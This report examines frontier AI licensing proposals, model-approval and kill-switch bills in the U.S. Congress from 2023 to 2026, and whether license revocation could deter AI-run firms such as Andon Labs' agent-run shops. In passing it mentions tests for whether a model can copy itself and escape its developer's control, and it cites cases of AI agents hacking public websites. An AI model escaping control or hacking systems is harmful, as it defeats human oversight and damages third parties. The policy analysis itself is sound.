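# Frontier AI Licensing Proposals and License Revocation as a Deterrent for AI-Run Firms

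## What is a license for frontier AI, and what is an AI-run firm?

Under frontier AI licensing, a company would need a government's permission to build or release the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the government could revoke that permission. Legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed versions of it since 2023. Part of its appeal comes from a long-standing argument in economics that a valuable license keeps its holder honest, because a firm that expects to earn money under the license for years will hesitate to risk it for a quick gain. Economists developed this argument for banks and other licensed trades, where people make the decisions. AI systems now make many of the decisions in a few firms, and it is far from obvious that the threat of losing a license works there too.

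### Licenses and their near relations

In this report, a license is a government permission without which an activity is illegal. A surgeon who operates without one breaks the law even if the surgery is done well. People discussing AI often confuse this with a copyright or software license, which is a private permission. The owner of a program, or of a model's parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training), lets other people copy and use them on stated terms. The owner may sue someone who breaks those terms, but no official has judged whether anyone is fit to use the program or model. When a company publishes a model "under a license", it nearly always means this private kind.

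Registration requires less than licensing. A firm must identify itself and perhaps say what it does, but it doesn't need prior approval to do it. Certification involves a judgment of quality, but the activity is legal without it. For example, a farm can sell carrots without an organic certificate as long as it doesn't call them organic.

Model approval is closer to licensing, and people often confuse the two. It permits one model or one release, much as a drug regulator approves one drug. A drug company that loses an approval can still sell its other drugs. Losing a license that covers the whole company does far more damage, because it stops all of the company's licensed business at once.

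Revocation is the permanent withdrawal of a permission. It is harsher than a fine, which leaves the permission in place, or a suspension, which is temporary. A regulator can also refuse to renew a license, but only when the license expires.

### What a government could license

The broadest option is to license the company, so that it may not develop frontier models without permission. A narrower scheme would require permission for each training run, the long computation that produces a model. Revoking that permission stops the next model but doesn't affect one that has already been trained. A government could instead require permission for release, when the public or paying customers first get access. This works less well for an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes, because people who have downloaded a copy keep it.

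Other schemes would license someone other than the developer. A license for use would apply to anyone who deploys a model in a sensitive setting, such as a hospital, and a license for chips would apply to anyone who sells or operates computing hardware above some size. People in the field call this hardware, and the data-center capacity around it, compute.

The newest candidate for licensing is the agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a bank account. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law will have to act on agents directly, including by granting and denying them licenses. But an agent can copy itself, split and merge, so it is hard to say exactly what a regulator would have licensed. They therefore propose the A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run.

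Private companies also grant permissions that they can revoke. Every agent runs on compute that somebody supplies. A business that rents a model reaches it through an API credential, a digital key that lets the business's software use the model on the provider's machines. The supplier of the compute or the model can usually cut off a customer with far less procedure than a government agency would have to follow.

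### Who makes the decisions

An AI-run firm is an organization in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, such as what to stock, what to charge, whom to hire, or (in a laboratory) which experiment to run next. The definition does not depend on ownership, because every firm described below has humans behind it, and a human owner who never looks at the books is not running the business. An AI-run firm can also employ humans, such as the staff who make coffee in an AI-run café.

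*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes OpenAI's five stages of AI development. The third stage is agents that can act for a user over several days, and the fifth is AI that can function as an entire organization. Hadfield and Koh warn against assuming that such systems will behave like the profit-maximizing firms of economics textbooks. Developers train agents toward a goal but cannot be sure which goal the trained agent actually pursues, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on the fear of lost profits.

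The term "AI-run firm" covers two kinds of business, and the difference matters for almost every question about licensing. One is an AI developer whose own models do more and more of its research and operations. A license for frontier AI would apply to it directly. The other is an ordinary business, such as a shop, that runs on agents rented from a developer. It would never seek a frontier AI license. It needs the same permits as any similar business, plus an API credential.

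### Developers whose models do the research

The best-known figure for the first case comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's September 2026 estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That figure was for August, compared with under 1% for February. The word "leads" needs care because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and humans still supervise the work.

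Figures for code are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at over 80% in May 2026, and in an October securities filing Anthropic put the September share above 90%. But people can still make nearly all of a firm's decisions when AI writes nearly all of its code, so the 26% is the better guide to whether AI runs the firm. By that measure Anthropic is not an AI-run firm, because Claude did not lead about three quarters of the research. The estimate also does not cover the rest of the company's business, such as its finances or its dealings with governments.

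Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast. Models have also become more capable. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. The evaluator METR found that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. No one has shown that an AI developer run mostly by its own models exists yet, but it would be rash to design a licensing law on the assumption that none will exist.

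### Shops that run on rented agents

There are working examples of the second case, most of them small and odd. In an early 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages on Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves and, without the agent knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

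Claudius lost money. It turned down a chance to get $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees talked it into many discounts, and its worst single loss came from buying a lot of tungsten cubes and offering them below cost. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the "employee discount", Claudius said it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was issuing them again within days. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that agents were not ready to manage businesses alone, because the company's deployments had made no meaningful profit even with regular human intervention.

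The second phase went better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the experimenters switched to newer Claude models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, gave it software for tracking customers and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business spread to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The experimenters also added a second agent as chief executive, named Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new chief executive approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspected that the shop made money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, which is relevant to any proposal for one AI to supervise another.

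During this phase, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 federal law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In both cases the agents seem not to have considered the law at all, let alone weighed a penalty against a profit, and they backed down as soon as a person mentioned it. The threat of losing a license can do little to prevent a violation that the decision-maker doesn't recognize as one.

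In 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 to work with. Luna in effect served as chief executive and chose the products and prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it first had to be reminded of the policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of the AI, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

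A café in Stockholm has followed a similar course. Its agent, Mona, started in April on Google's Gemini model with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), because the agent had no record of old orders once they dropped out of the window. Within about a month the café had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of goods. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café was still unprofitable in November, with fewer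 than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model equaled or exceeded sales.

Accounts differ on how far AI runs these places. Lichtenberg reported that Lukas Petersson, who heads Andon Labs, told a business conference in June that the businesses have no human decision-makers and that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities. In one of the accounts that Slashdot quotes, a clerk at the San Francisco store said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that keeps a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions. A visiting reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp whatever Luna decided. Petersson has a product to sell, so the clerk's version deserves some weight. Even so, Luna picked the goods, set the prices, and hired and fired, and a person who only signs off on such choices is not making them. The store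 therefore probably counts as an AI-run firm, though only barely.

More AI-run firms are planned. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company, with access to email, telephone and banking. Y Combinator's *Light Anchor*, a startup's description of its own business, describes one flagship consumer brand and several experimental stores, all run by agents, and plans for thousands. In June, Petersson guessed that AI could already replace the people running a vending business, and might do the same at a company like Walmart in two years and in health care in five.

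### Enough to lose

A bar that sells a beer to a fifteen-year-old makes a few dollars but risks losing its liquor license. The license's franchise value is all the profit the owner could still expect to make with it. The central question is whether a revocable license can be valuable enough to an AI-run firm that the risk of losing it deters misconduct.

The threat of revocation plainly does not deter the café in Stockholm today, because the café has no profits to protect. Any fear of the authorities belongs to Andon Labs, which has a reputation and other ventures to consider. A leading AI developer, by contrast, has a great deal of future business at risk. Nobody knows whether the prospect of losing that business would still restrain the firm once its models, rather than its managers, were making most of the decisions.

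## Who has proposed licensing the companies that build frontier AI?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known proposal to license AI developers on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. Within four months of the hearing, senators of both parties had drafted two versions of the idea. By 2025 Altman was arguing against requiring government approval, and in 2026 OpenAI moved partway back toward supporting it.

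### The hearing of May 2023

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the three witnesses which two or three rules they would make. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Second, he proposed tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Third, he proposed audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

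Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had already raised revocation. He compared AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He suggested that an agency that could take a license away would give a company an incentive to do things right, "if you could actually be taken out of business." Altman answered that an agency should clearly have that power. Graham's point is the same as the economists' argument about valuable licenses. Neither man discussed how likely an agency would be to use the power.

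Graham and Altman also blurred the difference between licensing a company and approving a model. Graham asked whether "these tools" should need a license, which sounds like model approval, but then talked about closing the company. Altman spoke of licensing an "effort", which could mean a company or a model. His written testimony was milder than his spoken answer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold, along with incentives to comply, and did not mention taking a license away.

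Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the licensing threshold should be set. Altman said the easiest test was the amount of compute that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He said a test of capabilities would be harder to write but more accurate. Asked for examples, he named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would not need a license. Altman also told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the license was meant for systems much more powerful than those of 2023, which might take a long time to arrive. By that description, OpenAI's existing products would not have needed one.

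Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, preferred an agency like the Food and Drug Administration that would review safety before wide release and could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, also a witness, argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Montgomery saw no need for a new agency but, when Graham kept asking whether these tools should require a license, answered "some of them potentially, yes". Hirono doubted that regulation by use could work, since the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud.

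The senators liked what they heard from Altman. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency. Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

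### The Graham–Warren bill

About ten weeks later, Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. The 158-page bill mostly concerned large technology companies in general. It would have created a federal commission for digital platforms, with an office to license the "dominant" ones. Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, called the bill the first outline of the kind of agency Altman and Marcus had described.

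The bill would have classed a platform as dominant based on its monthly users and annual sales. Its definition of a platform included services that let people search or query a large volume of information, which Lenhart thought would probably cover generative AI tools. But a developer of a dangerous model would have needed no license if it had few customers or kept the model for internal use. Lenhart acknowledged that the size test had the advantage of keeping the burden of licensing off new competitors.

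A dominant platform's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would have had to certify every year that it was following the law's rules on privacy, competition and content moderation. The licensing office could have revoked a platform's license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had harmed users, employees, communities or others and that the platform had done nothing to address.

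*Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (Office of Senator Warren, 2023) states that platforms would risk their licenses if they repeatedly broke the law. The clause itself was much narrower. A company would have kept its license if its violations were frequent but minor, or if it had committed only one egregious violation. Even after several egregious violations, it might have kept its license by starting to remedy them once the office caught it. Such caution is reasonable, since revocation would close a service that millions of people use. Still, a manager reading the clause would have concluded that a first offense might bring a fine or a lawsuit but not the loss of the company's license.

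The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on July 27, 2023, the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On September 8, 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and the subcommittee's senior minority member, published a framework for an AI law. Its first item was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. The framework was an outline rather than a bill, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023).

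The framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and companies whose models are used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Many firms in the second group build nothing close to frontier AI. The senators wrote that all these companies should "register" with the oversight body, but they clearly meant more than adding names to a list. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the plan as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to companies with licenses.

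To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs:

- risk management, meaning a way of finding and reducing the dangers of its models
- testing before deployment
- data governance, or control over the data that goes into a model
- reporting of adverse incidents, when something goes wrong after release

All four programs are things a company does rather than results a model must achieve, so a developer could have run them all well and still built a dangerous model. Altman's second recommendation in May, a set of tests that each model must pass, would have caught that case more directly. The senators' approach has the advantage that an official can check whether a company runs a testing program without determining how dangerous a new model is.

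The oversight body could audit companies "seeking licenses". The senators did not say whether it could also audit companies that already held one. Auditing license holders matters more for deterrence, because a regulator cannot punish violations it never discovers. The senators also suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the federal body, and they wanted companies to face private lawsuits. The body's staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, to limit the risk of regulatory capture and of officials moving between the body and the companies.

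Supporters quickly identified gaps in the framework. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored licensing, wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) that a bill would need specific criteria for deciding which systems require a license. A fixed limit on compute would go out of date as developers learned to get more capability from the same amount of compute. The group also wanted a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that detect fraud or forecast demand. The executive director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had told a House committee that the country might need an agency "to license AI software". CSET argued that lawmakers first had to define the harms that companies should prevent. Lenhart welcomed the framework but told WIRED that she did not see how one body could have enough expertise to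 oversee everything from self-driving cars to housing.

The largest gap was revocation, which the senators did not mention. A company that abandoned its testing program would presumably no longer qualify for a license, but almost everything else is open. They did not say whether a single lapse would be enough, whether the body would first have to give a warning or try a suspension, who would hear an appeal, or whether the company could keep operating until the appeal was decided. It is also unclear whether a company without a license would have to switch off models its customers were already using or only stop building new ones. The second penalty is far milder, because the company would keep its current revenue. Without these details, neither a company nor its investors could have estimated what a violation might cost.

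### From "number one" to "disastrous"

Company licensing stalled without being voted down. One version stayed in committee, and the other had no legislative text. This was partly because the drafters had not solved the hard problems of whom to license and on what grounds. Altman had also presented the license as something for later, which gave Congress little reason to hurry. But the change in political priorities was probably the larger cause.

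That change was obvious by May 8, 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, described largely friendly lawmakers and a discussion that centered on beating China. Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quoted the commentator Peter Wildeford as saying that the talk had shifted from reining AI in under President Biden to building it out under President Trump.

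Altman's most quoted answer that day was "I think that would be disastrous." In the machine transcript on Coconote, he was responding to a question about how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* contrasted this answer with his position in 2023, when a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation.

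Altman did reverse his position, though he never announced it and the headline overstates it a little. The question he was asked did not mention licensing, and hardly anyone would defend a process that the questioner had already called heavy-handed. He had also just spoken in favor of "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But a license is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not say that a lighter version would be useful, as someone who still wanted a licensing agency could have.

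Other companies had also changed their positions. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had called the Blumenthal–Hawley framework "a strong and positive step" in 2023. In 2025 he appeared alongside Altman at a Senate hearing, and Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) lists both among four executives who urged a hands-off approach. Another of the four led CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. In a written statement included in the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, CoreWeave complained that uncertain and conflicting rules raised costs and burdened newer companies most.

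### A partial return in 2026

Positions shifted again as the models grew more capable. In early September 2026, OpenAI was close to releasing Astra, the first model it had placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability. The Trump administration had reviewed the model under a voluntary arrangement, which Altman called a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A voluntary review involves much of the testing that a license might require, but OpenAI did not need the government's permission to release Astra, so there was no license to revoke.

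Within days, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products might threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a newer bill, which would set up a federal program to assess AI systems, and cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites. They wrote in a letter, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

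On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that grew out of a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and Jay Obernolte (R-California). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. Audits were third on Altman's 2023 list. OpenAI had not revived the first item, an agency that could revoke licenses.

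Trump and the Republican leadership of the House were not persuaded. Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and signaled that the House would not act before its recess. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Durbin had made nearly the same observation in 2023, but he took the industry's request for regulation as a sign of how serious the matter was.

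### Putting the whole company at stake

Losing a company license would cost a developer far more than losing approval for one model, and the loss would also cover models it has not yet built. For a fast-growing firm, those future models may be worth more than everything it sells today.

The size of the penalty also makes it hard to impose. Revocation would cut off every business and public office that relies on the company's models, including those that had nothing to do with the violation, and put thousands of people out of work. In a political climate like that of 2025, opponents would say the regulator had handed a victory to China. The company, with its entire business at stake, would fight the decision in every court it could. Its managers know about these obstacles when they decide whether to break a rule.

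A smaller penalty can create a larger expected loss if it is more likely to be imposed. Suppose, for illustration, that a company license is worth $500 billion and that managers see a one in 200 chance of losing it after a serious violation. The expected loss is $2.5 billion. If approval for a single model is worth only $20 billion, but the government would withdraw it in one case out of four, the expected loss is $5 billion. That is twice as much, from a penalty one twenty-fifth the size. Under the Graham–Warren clause, the chance of losing the company license after a first violation would have been zero, because the clause required repeated misconduct.

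## Which proposals would require approval of each model or let government stop one?

After company licensing stalled in Congress, lawmakers turned to individual models. A government with power over models can refuse to let a developer release a new one or order it to switch off one that customers already use. The developer keeps its right to operate in both cases. A refusal costs the developer the profit it expected from the new model but doesn't affect its existing sales. A shutdown order cuts off revenue the developer is already earning and takes away a service its customers may depend on.

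By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law granting any of these powers, but it had at least five bills or drafts to choose from. They differ mainly in who must prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

### Designs modeled on drug approval

Much of the thinking behind these proposals goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting them, safeguards on a released model often fail against people determined to get around them, and copies can spread through theft or open publication until nobody can recall them. Because fines come after the damage, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a government might require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one.

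A deployment license does nothing about a model that a thief copies before release or that the developer only uses internally. A development license would cover both. But an official deciding whether to approve a training run has little evidence about the model, because it doesn't exist yet. The official can check the developer's security and testing plans, but has to guess at the rest.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval procedure for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need two main approvals, one before a large training run and one before deploying the resulting model, and monitoring would continue after release. Salvador expected five difficulties: developers might deploy without permission, regulators would have to define when a model is ready, experiments on models would have to become reliable, harmless models would need a way to skip the process,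 and the process could become too burdensome.

A developer refused approval before training loses a plan and perhaps some time on its chips. If it is refused after training, it loses a finished product on which it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, so it will lobby and sue harder to reverse the decision. A regulator will therefore find it easiest to refuse before training, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

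Both designs resemble the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) and found that it fits badly in four places:

- **The product.** A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is hard to say what exactly the regulator approved.
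- **The odds.** Clinical trials produce rates of side effects. Nobody has comparable figures for a model escaping its developer's control.
- **Who gets hurt.** A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, while a model can harm people who have never used it.
- **Who is responsible.** One company may train a model that another modifies and several more sell.

Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether, and thought governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. For deterrence, the most serious of the four problems is probably the difficulty of defining the product. If a developer can adjust a refused model slightly and apply again a month later, the refusal delays the developer by only a month.

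American drug law also lets the health secretary immediately suspend approval of a drug already on sale if it presents an imminent hazard to public health, and hold the hearing afterwards. A secretary first used this power in 1977, on the diabetes drug phenformin. One of the current AI bills has a similar provision.

### The Senate framework of 2024

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a framework for what they called extreme risks, meaning AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations that were either general-purpose or intended for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber work.

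The senators proposed controls at three points. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of compute would have had to report big purchases and check who their customers were. Developers would have had to notify the government before training a covered model and get a license before releasing it. Licenses would have come in tiers, so a developer could publish a low-risk model openly but might have to restrict a riskier one to customers it had vetted.

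The tiers are useful because a regulator who would never ban a popular model outright might still limit it to vetted customers. Most later bills seem to lack them.

Romney and several colleagues introduced a bill along these lines, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, in December 2024. The text published by Congress has sections on an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and on oversight of frontier models, chips and rented computing. The bill lapsed when the session ended within weeks.

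### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, is the oldest of the current bills. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they take part. The department could demand the model's code and parameters. Developers wouldn't have to pass the tests, so they could still release a model that did badly, although the department would know the result. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

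On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies.

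The FRONTIER Act has existed in three versions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan and Obernolte circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The bill introduced in July had no such time limit. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

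Two stronger proposals followed. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the fullest comparison so far, finds that the SAFE draft, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It ranks SAFE as the strongest of the three.

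Other plans are less formal. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block a release. They had not published a text (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his own plan in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

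| Proposal | What the government could do | Testing and related duties | Who decides, and on what basis | Procedure and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Keep a developer that avoids testing from deploying | Department of Energy tests models | Taking part is enough; no passing grade | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Developer keeps a working means of shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security; system can cause catastrophic harm | Consultation with Commerce and the intelligence director |
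| FRONTIER Act, July text | Suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use | Licensed private evaluators | Secretary of Commerce; imminent catastrophic risk | Orders last 45 or 90 days; hearing and appeal; up to $10 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block dangerous models | Independent verification organizations | Commerce regulator; no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws stay in force |
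| MONITOR Act | Withhold the approval needed for release | Independent verification organizations | Commerce regulator | Developer must wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Block release, halt models in an emergency, limit the pace of development | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce; federal safety standards | Civil penalties and liability; most measures start after 18 months |
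| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Block release of certain models | Senators disagree over who tests | Government; extent of its power unsettled | Challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Ask a court to block a model | Evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court, without deference to Commerce | Court weighs harm to developer, users and public |
| Amodei's plan | Block risky training | Outside tests and evaluators inside labs | Government | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

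### Which models and which uses

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the July FRONTIER text both use the Romney group's threshold of 10^26 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

Larger developers would have more duties. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Only very large developers would have to hire an independent evaluator for ongoing assessments. The power to stop a model would apply to any frontier developer. This is sensible because a small company can train a dangerous model with borrowed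 money.

The July text also lets the responsible official raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is an odd flaw because algorithms have tended to become more efficient, so a model trained with half of 10^26 operations may in a few years do what only covered models can do now. The official is supposed to set the threshold to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to take efficiency into account, but could adjust it only by raising it. Congress would have to pass another law to cover the smaller model.

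Whether a bill covers internal use matters a great deal for a developer whose own models do much of its research. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the MONITOR Act requires approval before release. A company could therefore train a powerful model and use it to help develop the next one without seeking approval until it wanted to release a model. The July FRONTIER text would let the Commerce Secretary restrict internal use as well. Under SAFE, evaluators would test a model before internal or external deployment.

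SAFE goes further. Its draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's waiting period addresses the same worry more gently, by delaying when a much stronger model starts work on its successor. Both measures would directly limit how far a developer can become an AI-run firm, rather than threaten its profits as a punishment for misconduct.

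### Who does the testing

Under the MONITOR Act and both versions of the FRONTIER Act, private evaluators would examine the models. A company that pays its own examiner may get a lenient one. The July FRONTIER text addresses this risk by requiring evaluators to hold a license. The government would have to revoke the license on findings that include a misleading assessment plan, loss of independence from the AI industry and use of obsolete methods.

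An evaluator would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had failed to make them. This would give evaluators a strong reason to report problems in writing. These mandatory grounds for revocation are more precise than anything the senators wrote for developers in 2023, but they apply only to evaluators.

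The standard an evaluator would have to verify is less demanding than it sounds. The July text defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it sets no fixed limit on that risk. If a model promised enormous medical benefits, an evaluator could in principle accept a correspondingly large chance of disaster, and the estimates of both the benefits and the risk would be guesses.

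Anthropic's draft also relied on private evaluators, but let the evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that they would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator with no license to lose has little reason to risk a client's fees by being strict.

SAFE would use government evaluators instead. They would have no client to please, but the government would have to compete for enough skilled people with the companies it regulates, which pay very well. Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, described the testing as an outside set of eyes to check the companies' work, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

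ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the market for private evaluators in the July FRONTIER Act would take years to develop, while the bill would override state laws immediately. Until then, neither federal nor state government would have had much of a check on developers. Trahan's revision addresses the objection about state laws by leaving stronger ones in place.

### Who has to prove what

Under an approval system such as the MONITOR Act's, the developer may not release a model until it has permission, so the model stays off the market if officials are slow, understaffed or undecided. Where government instead has a power to stop models, the developer may proceed until the government acts, so delay and indecision make release more likely.

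ARI complained that the July FRONTIER Act left the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer. That is right for ordinary releases, but the bill did contain an emergency brake. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it would work:

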